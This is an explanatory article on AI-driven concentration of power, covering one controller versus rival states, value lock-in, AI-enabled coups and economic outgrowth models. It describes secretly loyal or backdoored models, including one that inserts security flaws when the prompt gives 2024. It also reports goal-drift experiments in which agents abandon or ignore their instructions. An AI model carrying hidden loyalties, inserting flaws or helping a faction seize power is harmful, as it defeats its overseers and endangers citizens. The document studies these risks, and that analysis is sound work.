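# One Controller of Advanced AI or Several Rivals: Permanent Control and the Risk of Conflict

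## What is being compared: one controller, several rivals, and the way to each

Advanced artificial intelligence could give the people who direct it more power than any ruler or government has ever had. Writers disagree about whether that power would be safer with one holder or several, and about how dangerous it would be to reach either arrangement. These dangers exist even if the technology works as its owners intend, because they come from how people use it and how they treat each other.

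Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. A company with an AGI could hand it the work of its lawyers and programmers. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything. It might, for instance, design in weeks a missile defence that engineers have sought for decades. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that an ASI could be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. The step from AGI to ASI may be short, since an AI that does research can help build a better AI, which can then do the same. This is called recursive self-improvement, and Rendall and colleagues think its early stages may already be visible in the large role of AI coding agents in AI engineering.

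The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the debate one of its main terms, "singleton", in a short 2006 journal article, and returned to the subject at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The question is pressing in 2026 because American politicians now speak of AI as a race with a single winner. In 2024 a US commission on relations with China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI, and President Donald Trump has since proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues, who collect these statements, do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence.

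### Whose instructions the AI follows

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, the AI researcher Christiano (2018) calls an AI aligned with an operator H when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do." This is now usually called intent alignment. Christiano compares such an AI to a human assistant who works as hard as possible for an employer. If the assistant buys apples because the employer seems to like them, but the employer in fact prefers oranges, the assistant is mistaken but still aligned. Knowing more would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned. Christiano concedes that the definition is very imprecise, since it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine, and harder still to say what "what H wants" means. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave the standard example of failure, an AI that works towards a future full of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

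The definition doesn't require H to be decent. If a head of state tells an intent-aligned AI to identify every critic of the government, the AI will try to do so. Some researchers would prefer value alignment, in which the AI aims at what is good for people in general and might refuse such an order. Seth Herd argues in *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment* that the leaders of AGI projects will probably try intent alignment anyway, because it looks easier and safer in the short term and appeals to them more. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd describes obedience to instructions as already the main target in practice. If that is right, the outcome depends heavily on who gives the instructions.

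The controller, H, is the person, group, company or state whose instructions an advanced AI follows. A president with sole command of a military AI is a controller. So is the leadership of a company that runs the only ASI in existence, but its chief executive and board may want different things. Until they settle who decides, "what H wants" has no single answer.

### One holder of power or several

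A world is unipolar when one controller of advanced AI dominates the rest, and multipolar when several have comparable strength. If the United States alone had an ASI and could safely ignore every other government, the world would be unipolar. If the United States and China each had one and neither could overrule the other, it would be multipolar.

A world goes from several rivals to one controller when someone gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all others. It is unclear how large that lead must be, even in past cases. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader proposed that the United States may have had such an advantage when it alone had atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing a huge territory and most of its factories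 to Germany, and would hardly have collapsed after losing a few more cities. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, a small group of people inside it would have found that hard. A country's lead is therefore not the same as a lead for a faction inside it, though an AI that replaces the faction's human helpers could narrow the difference.

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and could control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would qualify. So would a moral code, if enough people followed it and enforced it on the rest. A government of the whole Earth would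 not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

A singleton need not have one person or clique in charge. *Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity* (Jurkovic, 2025) describes a unipolar scenario in which a nuclear-armed state secretly builds the first ASI and can then make any demand of other countries. In one of its multipolar scenarios, the nuclear powers agree to put all frontier AI development in a single complex of data centres, under inspection, and build a superintelligence there that serves all their governments. Jurkovic calls this multipolar because no nation dominates, but it looks like a singleton by Bostrom's definition, since one agency would have the last word. People fear a single controller mainly because so few people would have a say, and a jointly run project would address at least part of that fear.

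Bostrom gives reasons for and against a singleton. It could end arms races, which are costly even when no war follows, and prevent a future scramble for resources in space. It could also stop a lone state or group from using a technological lead to take everything for itself. That last benefit depends on timing, because a singleton that already existed by agreement might share the gains widely, whereas the winner of a race might become the singleton and keep them. The main objection is that "All the eggs are in one basket." A badly run state today loses ground to its competitors. Some of its people emigrate, others look at richer neighbours and demand reform, and in the worst case a foreign army intervenes. A bad singleton would have no competitors to exert these pressures. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies inside itself for this reason,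 but this works only if the singleton is good to begin with.

The lack of outside correction matters most if there is lock-in, a state in which some values or some holder of power cannot be displaced for a very long time. One example would be a dictator whose police are machines that never tire or defect. Another would be a permanent, enforced ban on slavery, so lock-in is not bad in itself. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AGI would make lock-in lasting millions of years technically feasible.

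### After the contest and during it

Two rival states could each have an AGI and a humane government, so that people would live well whichever state won. But each government might fear what the other would do with a lead, and one might bomb the other's data centres to avoid falling too far behind. If the bombing started a nuclear war, it would no longer matter how well either state would have governed.

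The reverse can happen too. A company's leadership could take control of a country without violence and then govern it cruelly forever. An argument that a secure ruler would be kind leaves open how many people would die in the contest for control, while an argument that rivals tend to fight leaves open how people would live afterwards. The arithmetic below separates these two questions, using this reference's own illustration and arbitrary numbers.

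Let *a* be the chance that the attempt to gain sole control ends in catastrophe, and *c* the chance that continued rivalry does. Let *g1* be the chance of good government under one controller, if the world gets that far, and *g2* the same chance under several. The overall chance of a good outcome is then:

- one controller: (1 − *a*) × *g1*
- several rivals: (1 − *c*) × *g2*

| | *a* | *g1* | *c* | *g2* | One controller | Several rivals |
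|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.665 |
| Case 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

In case 1, the single controller is the better choice even though the rivals would govern slightly better, because rivalry is three times as likely to end in disaster. In case 2, the chances of disaster are the same but the quality of government differs, and the rivals become the better choice. With these values of *a* and *c*, the single controller comes out ahead whenever *g1* is more than about 78% of *g2* (0.7 divided by 0.9). Someone who thinks a single controller is nearly as likely as a group of rivals to govern well should therefore prefer the single controller, but someone who thinks it only half as likely should prefer the rivals.

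The formulas leave out several things. They count government as either good or not, so a dull but harmless regime is scored the same as one that tortures people. They allow an attempt at sole control only to succeed or end in catastrophe, although it might fail and leave the rivals where they were. They also leave out time. The danger in *a* comes mostly in one period, while the danger in *c* accumulates for as long as the rivalry lasts. A 1% risk of catastrophe each year adds up to about 30%, the figure in the table, after 35 years and about 63% after a century. A short rivalry that ends in a firm agreement could therefore be much safer than the table suggests, and an endless one could be much more dangerous.

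### Why the attempt at sole control is itself dangerous

Nobody starts with sole control. The future controller has competitors, and they may see that it is gaining control, so it would be a mistake to set *a* at zero and compare a peaceful world under one controller with a dangerous world of many. Bostrom warned that creating a singleton could have drawbacks and risks, especially if one nation tried to do it by force while its opponents still had significant power. He added that trying to prevent one could have drawbacks too.

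*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a paper on superpower strategy, models a race in which the country with the best AI also improves its AI fastest, so its lead can only grow. A country that has fallen behind and can see this happening will at some point conclude that waiting means total defeat, and is then likely to strike. The race ends when one country wins, a laggard starts a war, or AI escapes human control. Much of this depends on the premise that access to AI overwhelmingly decides who prevails. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that the laggard would strike, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to picture a government attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a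 decisive advantage.

In the table's first case, if *a* rises from 0.1 to 0.27 and every other number stays the same, the single controller loses its advantage, even with a 90% chance of governing well.

Jurkovic is much more pessimistic about both routes. Jurkovic estimates a 25% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, if the leading project tries for a unipolar outcome, and a 75% chance if it tries for a multipolar one. In the terms used above, *a* would be 0.75 and *c* 0.25, so a single controller would have to be three times as likely as the rivals to govern well to offset the greater risk of catastrophe on the way. Jurkovic also thinks the project is twice as likely to try for a unipolar outcome as a multipolar one, which gives overall probabilities of 17% for a unipolar outcome, 25% for a multipolar one and 58% for catastrophe.

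These are one forecaster's guesses, and they don't fit the comparison exactly. Jurkovic's most likely catastrophe is a takeover by the AI itself, which intent alignment rules out, so both risks should be lower for AI that obeys. Several of the multipolar stories also involve a treaty or a joint project, so the figure of three in four reflects cooperation more than continued competition between rivals.

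### What could inform the four numbers

The useful evidence for *a* concerns the size and speed of a lead. Researchers can use growth models to estimate how quickly a small head start becomes overwhelming, and strategic studies to assess whether others would notice in time and what they would do. A lead that built up over years in plain view would leave far more opportunity for a preventive attack than one that appeared overnight.

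Game theory, simulated crises and the record of nuclear deterrence all bear on *c*. Game theory can explain why two governments that both want peace may fail to keep it. All three are harder to apply because the weapons in question may not exist yet.

*g1* is the hardest to assess because no ruler has ever had secure power, meaning power its holder has no reason to fear losing. Psychologists and historians have studied only people who could still lose their power, from experimental subjects with a little of it to rulers with a lot. Predictions of how people would change once they had nothing to fear therefore rest on moral arguments. Herd, for example, expects most people to become kinder. There is far more information about *g2*, since the world has always had several powers at once and there are detailed proposals for sharing control of AI among them.

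The four numbers also affect one another. Jurkovic notes that a secret military build-up is easier for a state willing to watch its scientists and restrict their movements around the clock. A race for sole control may therefore favour governments that care less about personal freedom. The relevant *g1* is the value for the likely winners of such a race, who may be worse than the average head of state.

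## Could one controller's hold last indefinitely? The technical argument

A cruel winner would matter less if its rule ended as other bad regimes have. In *AGI and Lock-in*, written in 2022 and released by the research organisation Forethought in 2023, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that with AGI it might not. They think people with AGI could preserve detailed values without loss for very long periods, and could build an institution of AI systems that would pursue those values until something outside stopped it. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and armed it, it could last for at least millions of years and perhaps for trillions.

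The paper assumes AGI that costs no more than human workers, but its argument doesn't require superintelligence. It also doesn't predict that all of this will be possible as soon as AGI arrives, since AI that is stable enough may take longer to develop.

### What ended earlier regimes

A sceptic would naturally point out that no such hold on power has lasted. Finnveden and colleagues reply by examining what brought earlier regimes down and asking whether each cause would still operate under a controller of advanced AI.

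Foreign intervention is one reason regimes fall. Nazi Germany, which called itself a "Thousand-Year Reich", fell after twelve years because it lost a war. Foreign countries can also weaken a regime without invading. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their own system because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier. AGI would not by itself remove these foreign pressures. A world government would, but the paper claims only that one would be feasible if enough of the world wanted it.

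Rulers also grow old and die. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god but Aten, and the old religion gradually returned after his death. Medicine developed with AGI might stop ageing, or a ruler could leave decisions to an AI that never ages. It is unclear how much this would help. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would keep power only four years longer without ageing. If Sandberg is right, most dictators lose power in some other way first, and stopping ageing would do little to make their rule permanent unless the other threats to it were also removed.

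New technology can change what people value or who has power. Farming gathered people into larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Technology would stop causing such changes once nothing important was left to invent. Until then, the authors think, a power already far ahead of everyone else could survive inventions that happened to suit its opponents. They admit that it might face awkward choices. If a new technology led its people to want a different regime, it could not keep power, obey them and leave their beliefs alone all at once.

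The last cause is rebellion from within. A ruler today depends on soldiers and police, who can launch a coup or stand aside while others do. If loyal AI systems replaced them, human defections would matter little, and an unarmed crowd would face a force that could outnumber it.

The philosopher William MacAskill takes up this argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines a Stalin who could copy his mind onto computers and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. This might be a poor plan because, as Finnveden and colleagues point out, people's goals are partly about themselves. Each copy would pursue its own happiness, and the copies could end up fighting one another. An AI designed without personal ambitions would be a safer choice. MacAskill also expects that rulers could design later generations to approve of the regime, and would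 then not need a police state.

### Storing the orders and carrying them out

Written texts preserve too little of their writers' thinking to settle questions that arise later. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would think of gene editing. An AGI that had spent years discussing difficult cases with a regime's founders could answer such questions on their behalf, and a computer emulation of a founder's brain could answer them directly.

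The stored mind must also survive copying errors and failing hardware. Finnveden calculated how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years. If each bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any given day, a bit stored once has only a 0.4% chance of lasting the billion years unchanged. If three copies of each bit are kept and reset daily to the majority value, an error survives only when two copies flip on the same day, which leaves about two million errors in the petabyte. With five copies, the chance of even one error falls to about 1 in 10,000. Keeping five copies at each of five sites, in case of fires and earthquakes, takes 25 times the original storage. That would be expensive for all of a civilisation's data but cheap for the few files that define its values. The calculation assumes that errors occur independently and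 that someone keeps replacing the hardware.

Getting AI systems to act on the stored values is harder. Nobody has solved the alignment problem, but Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only an easy version of it. Human-level AI would be enough. It could be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could forbid rival systems. Without competition, there would be time to test the AI thoroughly and inspect its internal workings. Its values would only need to be close to the founders'.

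Even an AI that starts out loyal has to keep learning about the world, and what it learns may change what it wants. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions rather than held in one place where they could be protected from change, and AGI may be similar. The paper therefore suggests ways for an institution to keep its original goals even if individual AI systems drift. For an important decision, it could start a fresh copy of the original AI and tell it only what it needs to know. Several copies, briefed differently, could also debate the question and vote. MacAskill compares this to having the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton interpret the US Constitution instead of the Supreme Court. For routine jobs, the institution could frequently reset AI systems to a tested state. Systems that needed long memories could work under supervisors with shorter ones, who would block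 anything catastrophic.

The institution could also assign an AI to watch every person. Renting eight graphics processors cost about $10 an hour in 2022, and together they probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the output of the world economy. The idea therefore depends on computing becoming much cheaper, though the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade. The authors doubt that so much watching would be necessary, since it might be enough to stop anyone from building very destructive weapons or settling parts of space that the institution doesn't yet govern.

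They are most confident that a regime could last millions of years on Earth, because one that accepted complete stagnation would also avoid most occasions for its values to change. To last billions of years, it would have to leave Earth before the sun made the planet uninhabitable, and it might meet aliens as strong as itself. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and they consider 20% a fairly safe minimum for the probability. They call the arguments about storage and defence solid. They are less sure about alignment and drift, where they know of no credible objection to total stability but cannot rule out every source of change.

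They don't argue that lock-in would be good, though they think some stability might be needed to keep bad values from ever becoming permanent. An institution could also be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as elections.

### One dominant power, or several that agree

The defence part of the argument assumes an institution with "uncontested military and economic dominance", and the other parts depend on that assumption too. Suppose the United States and China had AGI of about equal strength, and the American government wanted to fix its values forever. It would use slow, thoroughly inspected AI and hold back any invention that might upset its plans. If China took fewer precautions, its technology would pull ahead, and the American government would have to drop its precautions or accept defeat. In reply to a reader, Finnveden agreed that competition among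 several powers could prevent lock-in in practice.

Rivals could escape this by reaching a settlement. Treaties often fail because of a commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both sides but one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that states with different values could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise and give them the military means to enforce it. MacAskill describes a similar treaty between two countries. Each would have to verify that all of the other's military and police AI was loyal to the treaty, which would require far better methods of reading an AI's goals from its internal workings. Without them, each side would have to worry that the other had a hidden army.

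Lock-in could also happen without any agreement if defence became much easier than attack. Several regimes could then each fix their own values at home, and no outsider could dislodge them. MacAskill thinks star systems might be defensible indefinitely, unlike castles and trenches, which gave defenders only a temporary advantage. Whoever claimed a star system first could then keep it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, adds that AI might let a country commit irrevocably to retaliating against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliating would hurt the country. That commitment could deter an attack, but nobody could withdraw it if a reported attack turned out to be a false alarm.

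### Whether AI systems would keep their goals

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson objects that immortality is far from enough to keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, and their values often change greatly. Software doesn't die either, yet it "consistently rots". He also sees good reasons to doubt that an AGI would keep its values in a separate module that learning didn't change.

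The comparison with nations is weaker than it looks, since no nation can restore its founders from a backup. The point about software is harder to answer, because old programs usually stop working when the machines and programs around them change, and a backup doesn't fix that. Suppose an institution starts up its original AI after a thousand years and asks it to rule on a kind of being that didn't exist when the AI was built. The AI has to learn new concepts before it can answer, and learning them may change the concepts in which its goals are expressed. Finnveden and colleagues single this out as an especially difficult case.

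*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that value systems are too complex and too implicit to write down as a mathematical function. This would rule out preserving a founder's values as a formula, but not by storing a whole mind. The paper also argues that language models have learned people's implicit values from text and human feedback. But if the values can't be written out, testers can't compare a later version with the original line by line. They would have to infer any drift from the AI's behaviour or from what they could understand of its internal workings.

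Researchers can already observe drift on a small scale. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that managed a simulated investment fund. The models were told to maximise profit, while news and messages pressed them to cut emissions instead. The researchers scored drift from 0, when all the money was in stocks that fitted the profit goal, to 1, when it was all in other stocks. Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at about zero for 30 steps. The researchers then had the models take over from GPT-4o-mini partway through and showed them the record of its drift. Several continued in the wrong direction, and others recognised the correct goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably recovered.

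An AI-run institution would face such handovers whenever a new system took over an old one's files. The result supports the advice to tell a fresh copy as little as possible, but a copy that knows very little may judge badly. In another test, the researchers rewrote the original order halfway through, and two of the models kept following the old one. A ruler who changed an order could therefore end up with AI that ignored the change. The tests ran for a few dozen steps and set the models' goals in a written prompt, while Finnveden and colleagues consider AI whose goals come from its design and training. So the experiments show how drift can spread from one system to another, but not how fast it would happen over centuries.

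Training probably matters more than instructions here. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents drift more from instructions that conflict with values they learned in training. If a ruler seized an AI that others had trained to respect human rights and ordered it to persecute people without retraining it, the AI might gradually stop obeying.

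A supervisor that checked an AI's actions one at a time might approve them all and still miss goal drift, which "emerges gradually from locally plausible actions", according to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). The paper proposes training a second AI to detect and correct drift while the first one works. A permanent regime would need a more ambitious version of this supervision.

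### Mistakes that every copy shares

Some failures look easier to contain. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running AI agents, describes a test called Vending-Bench in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs that collapse into a "meltdown" loop, from which it rarely recovers. If such breakdowns are independent, having several copies of a model vote can contain them. If each of eleven copies has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that most of them fail together is about 0.03%.

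Voting among copies of an AI system can't correct a mistake that every copy makes. One reader of *AGI and Lock-in* imagined a civilisation permanently devoted to producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds an argument for a new design that seems to yield twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but all the civilisation's AI systems share the flaw in reasoning that makes it convincing, so they vote unanimously for the new design. From then on, the civilisation produces something other than pleasure.

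Finnveden largely accepted the point. A regime could repeat its reasoning under many different conditions and have many people and AI systems review it, though this would not settle whether the reasoning was correct. Or it could be extremely conservative, keeping most AI systems to narrow jobs, letting a few work on technology, and allowing none to do anything resembling philosophy, which Finnveden thought was a bad idea but possible. The reader was not satisfied, because new technology often raises philosophical questions, and because a method of lock-in that destroyed 99% of the future's potential value would also count as feasible. A ruler who cared only about staying in power might accept that loss, but one who wanted to fill the galaxy with happy people would not.

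Finnveden and colleagues also concede that their claim would hold only for institutions that refused to pursue some philosophical questions if careful moral thinking leads everyone to much the same conclusions, whatever they believed at first. An institution that kept pursuing those questions could then preserve only some starting ideologies.

### Would anyone do it?

Even if lock-in is feasible, someone must want it. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody may be willing to build an institution whose goal even its founders could never change. A ruler who expects to learn more has a reason to keep the option of changing course.

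But lock-in can happen even if rulers remain free to change course. By the paper's definition, a feature of the world is locked in once there is far less uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run. So if a dictator could repeal any law but predictably never will, those laws are locked in. MacAskill regards this sort of case as central. Some people might go further and alter their own minds. For example, a religious zealot might choose to become incapable of doubt.

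A ruler also doesn't need to decide everything at the start. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that is secure for ten years uses that time to make itself secure for another twenty, then another forty, and so on. Twenty such stages add up to about ten million years. With a 10% risk of losing power in each stage, the government would have a 12% chance of lasting that long, and with a 1% risk the chance would be 82%. For the risk per stage to stay constant, the risk per year has to keep falling, because each stage is twice as long as the one before.

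None of this makes lock-in probable. MacAskill makes the fullest argument that it is. He thinks it fairly likely that very extensive control over the future will become possible this century, and that some people will then try to exert it. Rulers who could live indefinitely would gain personally from staying in power. They would also have respectable reasons to build surveillance, such as preventing attacks with new biological weapons, and the same surveillance would protect their rule. MacAskill's historical examples, including the Albigensian Crusade and Stalin's Great Terror, are good evidence that people try to entrench themselves and their beliefs, but poor evidence that such attempts succeed for long.

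Finnveden and colleagues argue more generally that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. The chance might fall if people learn to guard against permanent rule, but they reply that a world in which such rule had become permanently very unlikely would already have stabilised in that respect.

MacAskill would like humanity to spend centuries debating its values before it does anything irreversible, with limits on competition in the meantime. Hanson responds that any central power strong enough to enforce those limits might end up locking in its own values. He worries much less that one group will take over the world. He thinks only a very sudden jump in a single AI's abilities might give anyone that much power, and he doubts that such a jump will happen.

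## How a lead could become sole control: coups, growth models and today's gaps

Hanson questions how anyone would get so much power in the first place, a step that comes before lock-in. There are two main routes. A small group could use AI to seize its own country's government, or the country with the best AI could grow until the rest of the world's economy was negligible by comparison. The routes can also combine, because whoever seized the leading country would also take over its lead.

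### Seizing a country from within

Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that more than 200 military coups succeeded in the second half of the twentieth century, mostly outside mature democracies. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he explains how coups succeed, using a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so each tries to join the winning side. Plotters therefore occupy the radio station and announce that the army is behind them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, it soon becomes true, and a tenth of the army can defeat the rest without a battle.

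Such a plan still depends on people. Officers may speak up, and a population that refuses to cooperate can make a country ungovernable. In Ghana, Davidson says, discontent with one military government spread so widely that the government handed power back to a more democratic one. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three ways advanced AI could remove this dependence.

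One way AI could enable a coup is by giving a single leader a loyal workforce of AI systems. A president who wants to defy the courts today needs officials to carry out the orders and soldiers to enforce them, and American soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution. The loyalty of robot soldiers would depend on their programming, and Davidson thinks it might be entirely legal under current law to make them obey the commander-in-chief. The Forethought report describes a scenario in which a government hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first, so in some situations the robots follow illegal orders. Once in power, the ruler could use AI to replace striking workers, and later even the people who had helped with the coup.

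The loyalty could also be secret. Hundreds of people help to build a frontier model, and any of them might expose a chief executive who tried to corrupt it. If obedient AI systems did the research instead, no human accomplice would be needed. The chief executive could order them to make the next model secretly loyal, and that model would do the same to its successors, including those that eventually controlled weapons. Researchers at Anthropic have built a simple example of a model with a hidden agenda, which wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the models of the time were not clever enough to sustain a sophisticated deception. But he expects secret loyalties to become possible before AI that deceives its developers for its own reasons, because a plotter can train the model on the tests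 it will have to pass.

A plotter with exclusive access to the most capable AI would not need human strategists, weapons engineers or hackers. Davidson estimates that if the head of an AI company secretly diverted 1% of the computing power used to develop a superhuman model, the AI running on it could do the work of a million brilliant people looking for ways to seize power. The AI could design weapons without engineers who might alert the press, or hack into robots that the army already had. A president could use it to find weak points in the constitution and outmanoeuvre the courts, while opponents had only weaker systems. Venezuela's leaders dismantled a fairly healthy democracy through political manoeuvring alone, though it took them many years.

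Davidson also describes obstacles to a coup. An army would probably have hundreds of specialised AI systems for different equipment, and a plotter would need hidden control over enough of them. Armed forces already guard against foreign sabotage, and those checks might reveal the plot. If two companies supplied the army, one company's AI could operate a robot while the other's could switch it off. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, added that chief executives have comfortable lives and might not risk them on an AI that could turn out to have its own hidden aims. Davidson replied that a company that had already released the AI widely must have accepted most of that risk. He agreed, though, that a plotter would have to push the AI into the army faster than competitors could, so fear of misaligned AI would also discourage coups. Developers could make coups harder by training AI to refuse to help.

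On AXRP, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a number he called "very made up". He supposed that somebody would have to attempt something outrageous and succeed, and he gave each step a chance of perhaps 40%, which makes 16% for both. He then noted that a company and a president offer separate routes to a coup, which might justify a higher figure. If each route had an independent 16% chance, the total would be about 29%, almost three times his original estimate.

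In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a republished interview from July 2025, Davidson again guessed that the risk was about 10%, this time over 30 years, compared with about 2% if existing political trends continued without AI. He gave no figure for the next five years. He considers China and Russia more exposed than the United States because their leaders have already done much of what a plotter elsewhere would have to do. But he expects the danger to pass, because once a government runs on AI that protects the balance of power, a coup could become harder than it is in any democracy today.

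### Outgrowing everyone else

A country could also become dominant without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the fact that national economies have grown at a fairly steady rate, doubling roughly every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same rate, the ratio between their sizes stays the same. AGI could make the growth rate rise, because money would then buy more workers in the form of AI systems and robots, and their output would pay for still more workers. Most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth this much.

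Forethought illustrates accelerating growth with the equation *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is a country's initial output, *t* is the number of years elapsed, and *k* is a constant. A country's growth rate is *k* times its current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The table applies the equation to two countries that neither trade with each other nor copy each other's technology. The starting values are arbitrary. The leader produces 60 and the follower 40, and *k* is 0.001, so they initially grow by 6% and 4% a year.

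| Years from the start | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The follower takes eight years and four months to reach 60, where the leader began, and reaches every later level with the same delay. But the leader's economy grows more in each successive period of eight years, so the gap in output widens from 20 to nearly 5,900. The equation gives infinite output two months after the last row. Real growth would have to slow before then, and the final shares would depend on when it did.

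*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives rough estimates of how fast an automated economy could grow. Factories that build other factories might double in number about every two and a half years. A robot that costs $100,000, does work worth $250,000 a year and costs $25,000 a year to run would pay for itself in less than six months. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that authoritarian countries might grow faster than democracies, because they can reinvest more of their income and are more willing to ignore environmental rules.

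Trade weakens the argument, since countries that trade tend to grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to grow alone, everyone else could form a trading bloc three times as large and outgrow it. A country or alliance therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already have that much. Britain's share of the world economy increased eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought calculates that a similar rise would take the share of the United States alone to about 70%. That figure makes sense if American output increases eightfold relative to everyone else's.

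Even a country with 70% of world output would depend on others. If trade stopped, for example, American chipmakers would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making chipmaking machines. Forethought thinks a determined leader could withstand the loss of trade. If all countries lost two thirds of their output, the leader would still have more than half of what remained, and an economy that doubled every year would soon recover. Just threatening to cut trade might win the leader better terms.

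Copying is a more serious obstacle, because followers can adopt inventions without the expense of making them. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying American training methods. Forethought also expects American AI to direct workers in German factories, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. Engineers in Germany could then take apart the robots built there. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales, and many Americans would object to impoverishing friendly democracies. A dictator with obedient AI could overrule both the companies and the public. After a coup, the leading country would therefore be more likely to try to outgrow the rest of the world, and more likely to succeed.

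In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one reader thought copying would matter much less because leaks and spying happen at human speed. If China's technology advanced a hundred times faster than normal, its secrets wouldn't reach the United States a hundred times faster. This is a strong point if people do the copying, but followers could use their own AI to spy and to reconstruct inventions. The commenters' conclusions also depended on how long each stage would last. Even the reader who expected one country to pull ahead accepted that others might nearly catch up if AI stopped improving quickly while factories still took many years to build.

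### What decides whether a lead grows or shrinks

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, tests these opposing forces in a mathematical model. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that the economy itself keeps widening until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance. It isn't sole control, and Sytsma leaves open whether the leader could turn it into military or political power.

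The model follows a leader and a follower, which may be countries or alliances, and assumes that AI can do any work a person can. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and the hardware available to run it. It measures each gap as a logarithm, so zero means the two are equal, 0.5 means the leader is about 65% ahead, and 4.6 means the leader is at about 100 times the follower's level. The income gap is 0.3 times the gap in ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, plus 0.7 times the sum of the gaps in quality and use.

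The central feedback is between quality and use. If *x* is the gap in quality and *z* the gap in use, and if hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start is over, then:

- yearly change in *x* = λ₁*x* + β*z*
- yearly change in *z* = ρ*x* + λ₂*z*

β measures how much a country improves its AI by using it, and ρ measures how much better AI encourages wider use. A negative λ₁ means that the follower catches up in quality by copying. λ₂ is always negative, because the leader eventually runs out of new uses and the follower finds the same ones. If both are negative, the lead grows when β × ρ is greater than λ₁ × λ₂. In one of Sytsma's examples, the gaps in quality and use would each shrink by nearly a fifth a year on their own (λ₁ = λ₂ = −0.2), but β and ρ are both 0.9. Their product is 0.81, far above 0.04, so the lead grows despite rapid copying. In another example, AI progress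 stalls: β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and both λs are −0.25. β × ρ is then 0.005, well below 0.0625, so the countries return to equality.

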